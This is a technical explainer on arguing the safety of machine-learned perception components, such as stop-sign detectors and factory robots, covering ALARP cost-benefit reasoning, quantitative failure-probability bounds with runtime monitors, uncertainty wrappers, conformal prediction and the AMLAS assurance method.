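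Evidence from operation covers both the model and the checks around it. A runtime monitor that flags a fraction *r* of the model's critical failures as doubtful reduces the component's failure probability from *p* to *p*(1 − *r*). If *p* is 0.0018 and the monitor catches half the failures, the probability falls to 0.0009. The developers can support this figure with records of what the monitor flagged and missed. The monitor also makes the robot wait more often.

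The evidence for improvement after release is a working procedure for reviewing difficult encounters and deciding when to retrain. ONR points out that an update can invalidate earlier assurance claims, so companies need a way to decide how much to recheck after each change. Developers should include the cost of rechecking when they decide whether an update is worthwhile.

### When to stop

Developers could continue almost any of this work indefinitely, because they can always try another combination of hyperparameters (the settings they choose before training) or collect another thousand images. As with neuron coverage, there is no established threshold for how much is enough. The Fraunhofer group's rule is to stop when the gains from each measure have levelled off so far that more effort is no longer reasonable.

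A team could apply the rule in four steps:

1. Estimate the current model's failure probability on analysis data.
2. List the available measures, with the expected cost and reduction for each.
3. Carry out the measure with the largest reduction per euro, then measure again and update the list.
4. Stop when no measure on the list offers enough reduction for its cost.

The last step needs a value for α. A curve of falling gains shows that further improvement takes increasing resources, but not what amount is reasonable.

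In an invented example, a gesture model starts with a failure probability of 0.0030. Its developers first correct wrong labels in the training data, then add more night images, and finally build an ensemble of separately trained models that decide together.

| Measure | Failure probability afterwards | Cost of the measure | Cost per 0.0001 gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | 0.0022 | €40,000 | €5,000 |
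| More night images | 0.0018 | €90,000 | €22,500 |
| Ensemble | 0.0017 | €400,000 | €400,000 |

Per unit of improvement, the night images cost four and a half times as much as the relabelling, and the ensemble costs nearly 18 times as much as the night images. The gains have clearly levelled off, but whether to stop before or after the night images depends on how much harm each improvement prevents.

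Suppose that 100 workers each meet the robots 5,000 times a year without giving way, and that the robots stay in use for ten years, making five million cases. Lowering the failure probability by 0.0001 then prevents 500 wrong detections. If one wrong detection in 100,000 kills somebody, this prevents 0.005 deaths, which is worth €10,000 at €2 million per death prevented. For simplicity, this figure excludes the added benefit of preventing injuries.

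Relabelling costs half of what it is worth, so the developers must do it however the rule is read. The night images cost 2.25 times their benefit and would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under the gross disproportion test, the developers would probably still have to collect them, because each worker's risk of death at this stage is about one in 9,000 per year, nearer the upper end of the tolerable region than the lower. The taskforce's proposal to drop the word "gross" could change this decision.

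The ensemble costs 40 times its benefit, which is four times the limit even with a disproportion factor of 10. HSE warns that some inputs to the calculation may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that exceeding the limit by less than this is not a compelling reason to reject a measure. The developers can therefore stop after the night images, but with little room for error, because the ensemble would cost exactly ten times its benefit if one wrong detection in 25,000 were fatal.

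The answer also depends on how many robots the manufacturer sells. If it supplies the same model to 40 similar factories, it pays most of the development cost once, but the benefit is 40 times as large. The benefit would then roughly cover the cost of the ensemble, excluding the computing power needed on each robot. A manufacturer that makes the ALARP argument for only one site may therefore rule out a measure that is reasonably practicable for the product as a whole.

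Stopping at 0.0018 would satisfy only the ALARP claim. With the same assumptions about harm, the mortality criterion gave a target of one in 5,000, or 0.0002, and this model fails nine times as often as that target allows.

Small gains are also hard to measure. If the developers test the last two versions on separate sets of 100,000 cases, they can expect about 180 errors from the earlier model and 170 from the ensemble that replaces it. Chance typically changes this difference of 10 by about 19, so the ensemble could look worse than the earlier model, or its improvement could look several times larger than it is. Testing both versions on the same cases helps, because only the cases where their outputs differ affect the comparison.

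### Recording one claim in pyAC

Data scientists produce most of this evidence, but few of them know the specialist software for assurance cases. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents pyAC, a framework that uses Python and Jupyter notebooks, which combine text, code and the code's output. An argument in pyAC consists of claims, measures and blueprints. A measure is a type of work that could support a claim, and a blueprint gives step-by-step instructions for one way of doing that work.

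The worked example uses a test set of traffic-sign images. Its main claim is that quality assurance during data analysis is as effective as reasonably practicable in reducing defects in these data. One subclaim covers images whose label does not match the sign they show. The measure is to find and revise incorrect labels, for which the blueprint uses a technique called confident learning.

Confident learning compares each label with the predictions of a model that was not trained on that image. For example, it marks the label "speed limit 30" as suspect if the model gives "speed limit 80" a probability at least as high as it usually gives to images labelled 80. A person then looks at the image and corrects the label if it is wrong. The notebook records the versions of the data and the model, how many labels were suspect and how many of those were wrong. The data scientist adds a conclusion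 about what this contributes to the claim and exports the notebook for an assessor, who can run the code again.

Jöckel and colleagues apply the ALARP principle here to defects in the test data rather than to model failures. Correcting test labels makes the measured failure probability more reliable, but it does not make a car safer. If one label in 200 is wrong, a test with 10,000 images contains about 50 wrong labels, while a model with a failure probability of 0.0018 makes only about 18 critical errors on the same images. A team that applied the same blueprint to training data could use the result in the model's own ALARP argument, as with the relabelling in the invented example.

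An auditor would still want to know whether the search went far enough. The count of corrected labels does not show how many wrong ones remain. The technique finds a wrong label only when the model disagrees with it, so if the labeller and the model both mistake a sign for the same other sign, the wrong label stays in the data. If the search model resembles the model under test, the corrections could make the tested model look better than it is, because they remove wrong labels that made its correct outputs look like errors but leave those that hide its real errors. Since a measure in pyAC can have several blueprints, the team could repeat the search with a different technique. Finding hardly any new label errors would be some evidence that further searching would find few more.

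### Objections and the group's reply

The Fraunhofer group acknowledges that the ALARP argument can be attacked on the grounds that too little is known about which measures work and how best to combine them. This affects the stopping rule, because developers must estimate what a measure will achieve before they pay for it. In the invented example, the developers had already spent €400,000 when they learned that the ensemble gained only 0.0001. They would not have built it if they had expected so small a gain, but they would have stopped too early if they had wrongly expected the same of the night images. Little theory exists to guide such estimates. Adelard notes that training several versions of a model on different subsets of the data, or on the same data in a different order, has unpredictable effects, and that all versions can share errors from incomplete requirements or incorrect training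 data.

Gains may also level off because the developers searched badly. If a team tries *n* random combinations of hyperparameters, the chance that none is among the best 5% is 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so after 59 attempts the team can be fairly confident that it has found a good combination. But that combination is good only compared with the others in the range the team searched. If the training images all come from the day shift, no combination of hyperparameters will make the model reliable at night, but gains will still level off.

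An auditor could test the claim that failure probabilities are as low as reasonably practicable by giving an independent team two weeks to improve the model. If the team finds a cheap improvement, the claim fails. Competitors' results are weaker evidence, since HSE does not treat a standard as reasonably practicable merely because a few firms have adopted it. Still, if another manufacturer has achieved half the failure probability, the developers should explain why they can't.

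Developers also estimate the costs themselves, so they could inflate them. Under Asquith's test, the owner makes the computation but must prove the result. HSE partly guards against inflated figures by letting a company count only the costs necessary for the measure, not those of a deluxe version, and requiring it to subtract any savings. An assessor with little experience of machine learning may still struggle to apply these limits. If the robot's developers price an ensemble of ten large models at €400,000, the assessor has to know enough to ask whether three small ones would achieve nearly as much for a tenth of the price.

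The group's response to the lack of knowledge is to collect data during operation and monitor the market. One way it suggests doing this is with safety performance indicators, which Koopman and Wagner described for self-driving cars. The group says these still need tailoring to arguments about learned models. An indicator turns part of the argument into a prediction that operational data can refute. For the robot, it could be the number of times per 1,000 cases that the scanner has to stop the robot after the model has reported that a person gave way. If the scanner catches nearly all such errors, the developers should expect about 1.8 stops per 1,000 cases, or about 75 a month in one factory that produces around 42,000 cases a month. If the relabelling and the night images had achieved nothing, there would be about 125 a month, and the developers would notice within weeks.

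This indicator would show whether the measures had worked as a whole, but not how much each one contributed. To measure each contribution, the developers could run earlier versions of the model on the same camera images without letting them control the robot. The group expects such evidence to build up into a body of knowledge that safety standards can use. For that to happen, manufacturers would have to publish what they learn, including which measures failed, or share it with the people who write the standards.

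The developers also find out whether their estimates were right too late to help the workers in the first factories, who already share the hall with the robot. Where the reliability of an AI component is very uncertain, ONR recommends stricter controls during early operation and says that operators may relax some of them as they learn more. The robot's manufacturer could start with a lower speed and a longer stopping range, and change them only after the indicator has stayed near 1.8 for several months.

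## Arguing that the target failure probability is met

The target claim is that the stop-sign recogniser has a probability of at most 0.002 of overlooking a sign without giving a warning. Kläs and colleagues show how to support this claim at a confidence level of 0.9999.

Earlier argument structures mostly supported such a target with test results and addressed other factors only qualitatively, if at all. Kläs and colleagues warn that a manufacturer may then abandon a useful system because test results alone can't justify it, even though checks during operation would have made it safe enough. The manufacturer may also overestimate the system's safety because the tests didn't account for wrong labels or use outside the specified conditions. They therefore propose a single sum that includes test results, checks during operation, wrong labels and use outside the specified conditions.

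### From the system's target to the component's

Kläs and colleagues take the figure of 0.002 as given. An invented case shows where it could come from. Suppose that one unintended crossing per million encounters with a stop sign is tolerable, and that the car also carries a digital map of stop signs. It then drives across only if the recogniser overlooks the sign and the map lacks it. If the map lacks 5 signs in 10,000 and the two failures are independent, the recogniser may fail with probability

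0.000001 / 0.0005 = 0.002.

The map makes the recogniser's target 2,000 times easier to meet, but only if the failures are independent. The division should use the probability that the map lacks a sign given that the recogniser has overlooked it. Roadworks could make this much higher than 0.0005, because temporary signs are not on any map and often stand at odd angles behind barriers. If the map lacks 5% of the signs that the recogniser overlooks, the car will cross 100 times per million encounters, so the recogniser's target has to fall to 0.00002.

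Even a slight dependence matters. If two parts fail with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail together with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If the two probabilities are 0.002 and 0.0005, a correlation of 0.001 doubles the rate of unintended crossings, and a correlation of 0.01 makes it eleven times as high.

A second neural network would be a worse partner than the map. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained networks on small academic data sets, varying the training data, architecture and starting weights. The errors of even the most different networks had a correlation close to 0.60. At that correlation, two networks that are each wrong in 1% of cases would be wrong together in about 0.6% of cases, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent. Special training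 could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) concludes that engineers should assume successive errors in measuring distance tend to occur together, unless there are strong arguments to the contrary.

### Testing alone

Kläs and colleagues begin with the simplest case, in which the car drives only on public streets in Germany, every label is correct and no monitor is running. The testers collect 100,000 images that contain a stop sign and count how many the model misses.

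A model exactly at the target would miss 200 on average, but a worse model could also get below 200 by luck. The limit therefore has to be lower. If *K* is the number of misses, the testers may accept up to *k*, the largest number for which

Pr(*K* ≤ *k*) ≤ 0.0001

when the true failure probability is 0.002. *K* has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 100,000 tosses of a very unfair coin. Kläs and colleagues arrive at fewer than 149 misses. (An exact calculation lets 149 pass as well and rejects 150.)

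This limit is quite demanding. A model with a true failure probability of 0.0015 is well within the target but would fail about half of such tests. To pass 19 times out of 20, a model needs a true failure probability of about 0.0013.

The same result can take the form of an upper bound. Let *p* be the highest failure probability compatible with the observed misses at the chosen confidence level. In this simplest case, the target claim holds if *p* is at most 0.002.

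### Use outside the specified conditions

Cars cross borders, and authorities redesign signs. New kinds of buildings and road users also appear over the years, so some images in operation will come from outside the target application scope. Let *q* be the share of such images. No test can sample everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, which is that the model always fails there. The overall failure probability is then at most

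*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*.

With *q* = 0.0005, the test has to show that *p* is at most (0.002 − 0.0005)/(1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015.

The assumption is pessimistic here, because French stop signs look much like German ones and a model built for Germany would probably recognise most of them. But nobody has tested this, so the argument cannot rely on it. Developers who want to count the model's successes in France can extend the scope to include it and add French images to the test.

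*q* cannot be estimated from statistics alone. Kläs and colleagues suggest using records of where similar vehicles have driven, recorded images, how often signs have changed in the past, and expert judgement that is pessimistic enough for the chosen confidence level. If *q* exceeded 0.002, even a perfect model would miss the target. The estimate rises with time. Once *q* reaches 0.001, the test must have shown that *p* is at most 0.001, so the argument for a model that passed comfortably in its first year may no longer be valid in its fifth.

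### What checks during operation add

A runtime monitor can flag some of the model's misses as doubtful. The car could then slow down, hand over to the driver or fall back on a less capable algorithm with a proven safety record. Let *d* be the share of in-scope misses that the monitor flags. The testers estimate *d* from the misses they observe. In the example, they have about 200, of which the monitor flags 85, or 42.5%. The lower bound on *d* at a confidence level of 0.9999 is only about 0.30. With ten times as many misses flagged at the same rate, the bound would rise to about 0.38. A good model produces few misses to test the monitor on, so its monitor is harder to assess.

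With *d* = 0.30, the allowed value of *p* rises from 0.0015 to 0.0021. The monitor more than makes up for the out-of-scope use.

A location check reduces the out-of-scope part. Suppose half of out-of-scope use happens outside Germany and the car detects 99% of that half from its GPS position. The check then catches a share *e* = 0.495 of all out-of-scope use, and the allowed value of *p* rises to 0.0025.

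More ambitious detectors, such as SafeML, try to recognise unfamiliar conditions by comparing the inputs that arrive during operation with earlier data and raising an alarm if the statistical difference is too large. Kläs and colleagues recommend such detectors but leave them out of the sum, because measuring what share of out-of-scope use a detector catches would require a representative sample of everything outside the scope, and no such sample exists. Testers can measure how often a detector raises a false alarm on German streets and show that it beats another detector on a collection of French images. Neither result shows whether it would catch a sign design that no authority has introduced yet. The GPS check can be counted because the condition it looks for is known in advance, and testers can use data on past journeys to estimate how often that condition arises.

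*Artificial Intelligence, uncertainties of Machine Learning*, a later article from the same institute, Fraunhofer IESE, uses SafeML to estimate scope compliance numerically during operation and demonstrates this on traffic signs. This estimate could be useful for deciding when to slow down. It could be included in the sum only if somebody showed how it relates to the share of out-of-scope use that the car catches, which would require the same missing sample.

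### The complete bound

The sum now has four quantities:

- *p*: an upper bound on the probability that the model overlooks a sign within the scope
- *q*: the probability that the car is outside the scope
- *d*: a lower bound on the share of in-scope misses that the monitor flags
- *e*: the share of out-of-scope use that the car detects

A dangerous failure can arise in two ways. In the first, the car is within the scope (probability 1 − *q*), the model overlooks the sign (at most *p*) and the monitor stays silent (at most 1 − *d*). In the second, the car is outside the scope (*q*), where the model always fails by assumption, and no check notices (1 − *e*). Multiplying along each path and adding the results gives

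*p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *d*) + *q*(1 − *e*).

Kläs and colleagues use *p*(1 − *q* − *d*) + *q*(1 − *e*) instead. This subtracts slightly too much, because it credits the monitor with catching in-scope misses even while the car is outside the scope. The difference is *pqd*, here about 3 in 10 million, which changes none of the rounded results. Their version also requires that *d* not exceed 1 − *q*, a condition the exact form does not need.

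The confidence level needs a larger correction. Both *p* and *d* are statistical bounds, and each may be wrong with probability 0.0001. The probability that at least one is wrong can be as high as 0.0002, so the confidence that both hold can be as low as 0.9998. To get back to 0.9999, the testers can calculate each bound at 0.99995, which lowers the number of misses they may accept by about four. The values of *q* and *e* rest partly on expert judgement and have no such confidence level, so the 0.9999 means little if the experts were too optimistic.

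The assurance case makes a claim about each quantity, and each claim needs its own support. For example, an auditor can accept the test result but reject the claim that the estimate of out-of-scope use is dependable.

### Wrong labels

An annotator may overlook a stop sign behind a hedge and label the image as containing none. The image is then left out of the set of stop-sign images, so if the model overlooks the sign too, nobody counts the miss. Images that are hard for people are often hard for models, so Kläs and colleagues again assume the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a real miss. If *w* is the probability of a wrong label, the true failure probability within the scope is at most *p* + *w*. The team can estimate *w* by having several people label the same images and measuring how often they disagree.

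One wrong label in 1,000 (*w* = 0.001) accounts for half of the target. With no other factors, *p* may then be at most 0.001, and the limit drops from fewer than 149 misses to fewer than 64. Halving the rate of wrong labels would raise the limit to 106 misses and may well take less effort than improving the model.

Kläs and colleagues argue that the sum has to include the remaining label errors, even if the team has reduced them as far as reasonably practicable. In their experience, reducing data errors to a negligible level would cost far more than is reasonable in most projects.

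Each row of the table adds one factor. The allowed values of *p* come from Kläs and colleagues, and the numbers of misses come from exact binomial calculations.

| Factors in the sum | Highest allowed *p* | Most misses in 100,000 images | Highest allowed *p* if *w* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 | 149 | 0.0010 |
| Plus out-of-scope use (*q* = 0.0005) | 0.0015 | 106 | 0.0005 |
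| Plus monitor (*d* = 0.30) | 0.0021 | 161 | 0.0011 |
| Plus location check (*e* = 0.495) | 0.0025 | 192 | 0.0015 |

The example would fail its own test because the roughly 200 misses in 100,000 images used to measure the monitor give an upper bound of about 0.0026, which is above even the loosest value in the table. The numbers were only meant as an illustration, and with about 135,000 images and the same rate of misses, the bound would fall below 0.0025. Still, a model whose true failure probability equals the target of 0.002 can pass only with both a monitor and a larger test.

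*An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components*, a poster by the same group (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues), treats label errors more strictly by adding them as a separate term, *w*(1 − *q*), which the monitor does not reduce. The last value in the table then falls from 0.0015 to about 0.0011. This version is safer because the testers measured the monitor on misses that the labels had revealed and have no evidence that it flags hidden misses equally often.

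### Conditions on the test data

All of these numbers depend on the test data being unseen, representative and correctly labelled. Jöckel and colleagues derive these three conditions from the statistical idea of a random sample. The sum can account for label errors, but *p* is meaningless if either of the other two conditions is violated.

The first condition is easiest to break after a failed test. Suppose that a model misses 200 of the 100,000 test images. The developers add 100 of the missed images to the training data, and the new model recognises those but still misses the other 100. It then easily passes a second test on the same 100,000 images. The improvement shows only that the model has learned the 100 added images, so it may be hardly better than before on a street it has never seen.

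Repeated tests are a problem even if the developers never see the images, because every attempt is another chance to pass by luck. The testers can control this risk by reporting nothing except "failed" and agreeing on a maximum number of attempts beforehand. If they allow ten attempts, each test needs a confidence level of 0.99999 for the whole series to reach 0.9999.

Data can also leak unintentionally. Successive frames of a drive are nearly identical, so a random split puts one frame in the training set and its neighbour in the test set. Patel and Jung (2026) report in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that the automotive specification ISO/PAS 8800 lists this as a lack of independence. The remedy is to assign whole drives to one set or the other.

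Near-identical images within the test set also cause a problem, because the limit of 149 misses assumes 100,000 independent cases. Suppose the testers photographed 10,000 signs ten times each, and the model either recognises a sign in all ten images or misses it in all ten. They then have only 10,000 independent cases, of which the model may miss five, so the limit is 50 missed images.

Patel and Jung show how much this can matter. They studied detectors that find cars in laser-scanner point clouds, and asked whether an uncertainty threshold chosen under one condition, such as clear weather, still kept wrong detections within a set limit under another, such as rain. Of 240 comparisons, 168 gave a definite answer when they counted every frame as an independent case, but only five did when they counted each recorded sequence as one case. The recordings contained thousands of frames, but one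 of the data sets came from only 45 drives.

Even representative data can mislead testers who look only at the average failure rate. Suppose a model misses signs at a rate of 0.001 in dry weather and 0.006 in rain. If it rains in 10% of encounters, the overall rate is 0.0015, which meets the target of 0.002, but the rate in rain is three times the target.

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the conditions of use into situations, such as combinations of weather and lighting, estimates the failure probability in each, and weights the results by how often each situation occurs. Applied to a detector of people and vehicles trained on driving images, the method revealed weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall rate had hidden. Its Bayesian estimates depend partly on what the developers assumed before they saw any data, so a team cannot simply substitute them for *p* and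 keep the confidence level of 0.9999. A team could instead calculate a confidence bound for each situation, but it would have to divide the permitted error among the bounds, and rare situations would need many more images.

### Uncertainty wrappers

The monitor in the stop-sign example is a black box that catches 85 of 200 misses. A real monitor needs some signal that an output is doubtful. A model's own confidence scores are a poor signal because they come from the training data and tend to be overconfident. Training a second model to predict the first one's errors does not solve the problem, because nothing guarantees the second model's estimates (*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, 2025).

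Kläs and Sembach proposed a different approach in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019). An uncertainty wrapper treats the model as a black box and looks at the circumstances in which it is working. Developers build one roughly as follows:

1. They choose factors that could affect the quality of the input, such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens.
2. They fit a decision tree that uses these factors to divide the target application scope into areas where the model fails at a similar rate.
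3. They run the model on fresh, representative calibration data, count its errors in each area and calculate an upper bound at a chosen confidence level.
4. They add a scope model that uses information such as the GPS position to estimate the probability that the system is outside its scope.

During operation, the wrapper finds the area that matches the current circumstances and reports that area's bound. Experts can read the tree and judge whether it makes sense, which they can't do with a neural network.

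In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested uncertainty wrappers on series of images that a camera recorded while approaching German traffic signs. They added artificial rain, haze, dirt and other defects in combinations based on weather records. The model misclassified 7.89% of single images. A majority vote over the images of the same sign reduced this to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image. With an extended wrapper that also uses the earlier images, they could guarantee an uncertainty of 0.0072 at 99.9% confidence for 65.9% of cases.

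This is a large improvement on the model's average, but still some way from the stop-sign target. If a car accepted only those 65.9% of outputs, it would have to treat the other third or so as doubtful, and the guaranteed rate of unflagged errors would be 0.659 × 0.0072, or about 0.0047. The comparison with the target is rough because the study counts every misclassification, not just overlooked stop signs.

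In the same study, multiplying the uncertainties of successive images, as if their errors were independent, gave highly overconfident results. A lens that is dirty for the first image is still dirty for the second, so ten agreeing answers provide much less evidence than ten independent ones.

The number of calibration samples in each area limits how low a wrapper's bound on the error probability can be. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 samples per area. With 200 samples and no errors, the bound is about 0.034 at 99.9% confidence, and lowering it to 0.0072 requires more than 950 samples without an error. Adding areas also lowers the guaranteed confidence that all the bounds hold at once. With 50 areas at 99.9% each, it falls to 95%.

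The approach also works outside driving. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs et al., 2023) describes wrappers for small neural networks that identify types of white blood cell. The data came from 100 donors' blood samples, with about 65,000 measured events in each. The bounds were calibrated at 99% confidence on 2.3 million events, but these came from only 33 donors. If the model's errors vary from donor to donor, the real number of independent cases is much closer to 33, and confidence in the bounds should be lower than 99%.

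Neither study built a scope model, because all the data came from within the intended scope. The evidence for wrappers so far therefore concerns only the monitor, *d*, and adds nothing to the work of Kläs and colleagues on detecting out-of-scope use.

How a system handles an uncertain output affects both its safety and its usefulness. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes several designs. The simplest replaces the output with a worst-case value whenever the uncertainty exceeds a fixed limit, so a stop-sign recogniser would report a sign. Another adjusts the limit to the situation and accepts more uncertainty when a failure would do less harm, for example at very low speed. This improves performance, but developers could misuse it. The car safety standard ISO 26262 warns them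 against dividing situations so finely that each one seems to need less protection than it should.

Some other methods provide no bound. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines weather, lighting and road conditions in a probabilistic network for automated parking. The network gives an expected performance and a variance at each moment. A car could use these to decide when to slow down, but the developers would still have to count how many failures this catches to include it in the sum.

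### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is another way to obtain a guarantee. It gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. *Reliable Hierarchical Operating System Fingerprinting via Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the usual procedure for classifiers. The developers set aside *m* labelled cases and score how badly the right label fits the model's output in each, for example as one minus the probability the model gave that label. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one at position (*m* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. For a new case, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

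To use this for stop signs, the developers would calibrate it on images of stop signs only. With 9,999 images and α = 0.002, the threshold is the 9,980th smallest score. For the next stop sign, the probability that the set leaves out "stop sign" is at most 0.002. The car would treat every image whose set includes "stop sign" as a possible stop sign, and would stop more often than necessary.

This does not settle the target claim without a separate test, because the 0.002 is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. An unlucky set can give a threshold with a higher failure rate, and the standard guarantee does not limit the chance of this to one in 10,000. Patel and Jung describe related methods that do include such a limit. One of them, Learn then Test, treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis and accepts it only if the data show, with a chosen confidence,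 that the error rate stays below the target. This is much closer to what Kläs and colleagues require.

*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches. Wrappers gave more reliable failure probabilities for single outputs, which conformal prediction was not designed to provide. For sets of answers, a combination of both adapted best to the situation. Developers currently have no agreed standard to guide this choice. In 2024, ISO and IEC registered a project for a technical specification on quantifying uncertainty in AI systems, and Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* project supports this work.

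All these guarantees hold only if operation resembles the calibration data, a weakness they share with the test itself. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that conformal methods may lose their coverage when conditions change. In Patel and Jung's study, a threshold that kept the average share of wrong detections at 9% in clear weather let it rise to 17% in rain. The usual measure of how well an uncertainty score separates right from wrong detections did not fall in rain, so developers who watched only that measure would have missed the increase. These figures treat frames as independent, and there were too few whole sequences to confirm or rule out the results.

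The transferred thresholds that passed the frame-by-frame test also rejected many correct detections. For a limit of 1% wrong detections, they kept at most 29% of the correct ones. A monitor this strict would help a team meet its target for false alarms, but the car would miss most of the vehicles that its detector had correctly found.

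## Arguing instead from safety requirements

The Fraunhofer group judges a learned model by how often it fails and by whether its developers could reasonably have made it better. Researchers at the University of York instead propose that developers argue a model is safe by showing that it satisfies safety requirements that engineers have derived from the hazards of the whole system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) first described the method, and Paterson and colleagues published a journal version in 2025.

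A team works through the six stages of AMLAS in parallel with development. In each stage, the team produces artefacts, such as documents, data sets and test results, and uses them to fill the placeholders in an argument pattern. For example, the placeholder for the system description becomes a reference to a particular architecture report. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency braking system, counts 34 artefacts in the whole process. The table lists the main ones.

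| Stage | Claim | Main artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component satisfies its share of the system's safety requirements in the defined environment | Descriptions of system, environment and component; the component's safety requirements |
| 2. Requirements | The model satisfies the machine learning (ML) safety requirements, which are a valid translation of the component's requirements | ML safety requirements; validation results |
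| 3. Data | The data for developing and verifying the model are sufficient | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; generation log; validation results |
| 4. Learning | The development of the model is sufficient | The model; development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model satisfies each ML safety requirement on inputs that its developers did not use | Verification results; justification of the verification data |
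| 6. Deployment | The component still satisfies its requirements inside the real system | Log of assumptions; platform validation report; integration tests |

The patterns join into one tree, with a development branch and a deployment branch below the scoping claim. The development branch runs through the requirements to verification, where the test results are. The arguments about data and learning attach to the side of this branch and give reasons to trust the data and the model that the verification claim relies on.

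### From a hazard to a requirement

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a detector that finds road signs in a self-driving car's video. A car that overlooks a stop sign may enter a junction at speed. In stage 1, the safety engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing by the number of stop signs on such a distance gives the acceptable probability of missing one sign. The detector judges single frames, however, and the car has many frames in which to notice each sign. The engineers therefore also consider the frame rate, the way the car combines successive detections, and the distance it needs to stop comfortably on a bad road. They arrive at three requirements:

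- SR1: the detector finds any stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: the probability of reporting a stop sign where there is none is below 1% in each frame.
- SR3: the detector places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

SR2 is there because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. SR3 matters in places such as motorway exits, where a sign may apply only to cars leaving the motorway.

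At 30 mph a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames a second takes about 180 frames. Under SR1, the detector can miss nine of them, which does no harm if they are scattered. But if the engineers apply the 95% to the frames of all signs together, a detector could miss one sign in 20 in every frame and still pass. SR2 also depends on the rest of the car. A false detection in 1% of frames means one about every three seconds, so the car must wait until it has detected a sign in several frames before it brakes. Waiting helps little with an advertising board that looks like a stop sign in every frame.

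None of the three requirements mentions learning, and conventional software would have to satisfy them too. In stage 2, the team translates them into requirements on the model's performance and its robustness. The performance requirement, MLR1, is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. Let *P*(*r*) be the precision at recall *r*. For a single class of sign, the average precision is

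∫₀¹ *P*(*r*) d*r*,

where a report counts as correct only if its box in the image overlaps the true box by enough. The robustness requirement, MLR2, is that the model keeps to this limit across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

The team must also show that the translation is valid, either through expert review or by simulating a car whose detector just meets the ML requirements. The translation is easy to get wrong, even with the figures in the example. Suppose that a detector finds the stop sign in 90% of frames, never finds it in the rest, and makes no false reports. Its average precision is 0.90, so it satisfies MLR1 but violates SR1. Raising the limit to 0.95 would exclude this detector but still not guarantee that SR1 and SR2 both hold, because average precision covers every possible reporting threshold and the car uses only one.

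### Data and training

The data claim in stage 3 has two parts. The data requirements must be sufficient to make it possible to develop a model that satisfies the ML safety requirements, and the data must satisfy the data requirements. Paterson and colleagues sort the data requirements under four headings:

- Relevance: the images are representative of what the car's camera will deliver (DR1), and all signs in them occur on British roads (DR2).
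- Accuracy: every labelled box contains the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it (DR3).
- Balance: each sign in the Highway Code has the same number of examples (DR4).
- Completeness: there are examples of every viable combination of the conditions in MLR2 (DR5).

In the example, the images were taken in Germany with a different camera. The team argues that the cameras are comparable and removes signs that do not occur in Britain. It merges rare wildlife warnings into one class, discards surplus speed-limit signs, and adds synthetic images because the set has too few images of heavy rain. It trains the labellers and checks a random sample of the bounding boxes they draw. The generation log records how the team made the data, and the validation results serve as evidence under each of the four headings.

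DR5 is the most demanding of these requirements. MLR2 has six conditions with three or four grades each, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, though some cannot occur.

In stage 4, the developers train the model and keep a log of why they made each choice. Here they choose YOLO, a widely used object detector, and start from a network trained for a self-driving truck, because the scenes are similar. They also record how much each training technique improved the results. Several candidates pass on the internal test data, so the developers plot missed signs against false reports and pick a candidate that no other beats on both. The log supports the claims that the type of model, its parameters and the development process are appropriate for meeting the safety requirements.

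### Verification and deployment

The developers must not have access to the verification data until they consider the model ready for release. These data need not be balanced or complete, and they usually contain a higher proportion of difficult cases than real traffic does. For the sign detector, the testers add images from the extremes of the ranges in MLR2 and combinations of conditions that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. If they have no real images of these cases, they alter existing images.

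Testing can't cover every case, so AMLAS also allows for formal verification, a mathematical proof that the model has a certain property. The tool DeepCert uses a mathematical model of fog with an adjustable strength. It can prove that fog below a certain level doesn't change the answer for any image in the verification set. In an illustrative graph, average precision falls below 0.90 once the fog passes level 0.5. If fog in normal operation stays below that level, the team can argue that the detector is robust to fog. The proof doesn't cover other images, and it depends on the accuracy of the fog model, so the pattern includes a separate claim that the formal model represents the network and its environment well enough. Paterson and colleagues add that such methods do not yet scale to many of the networks in industrial use.

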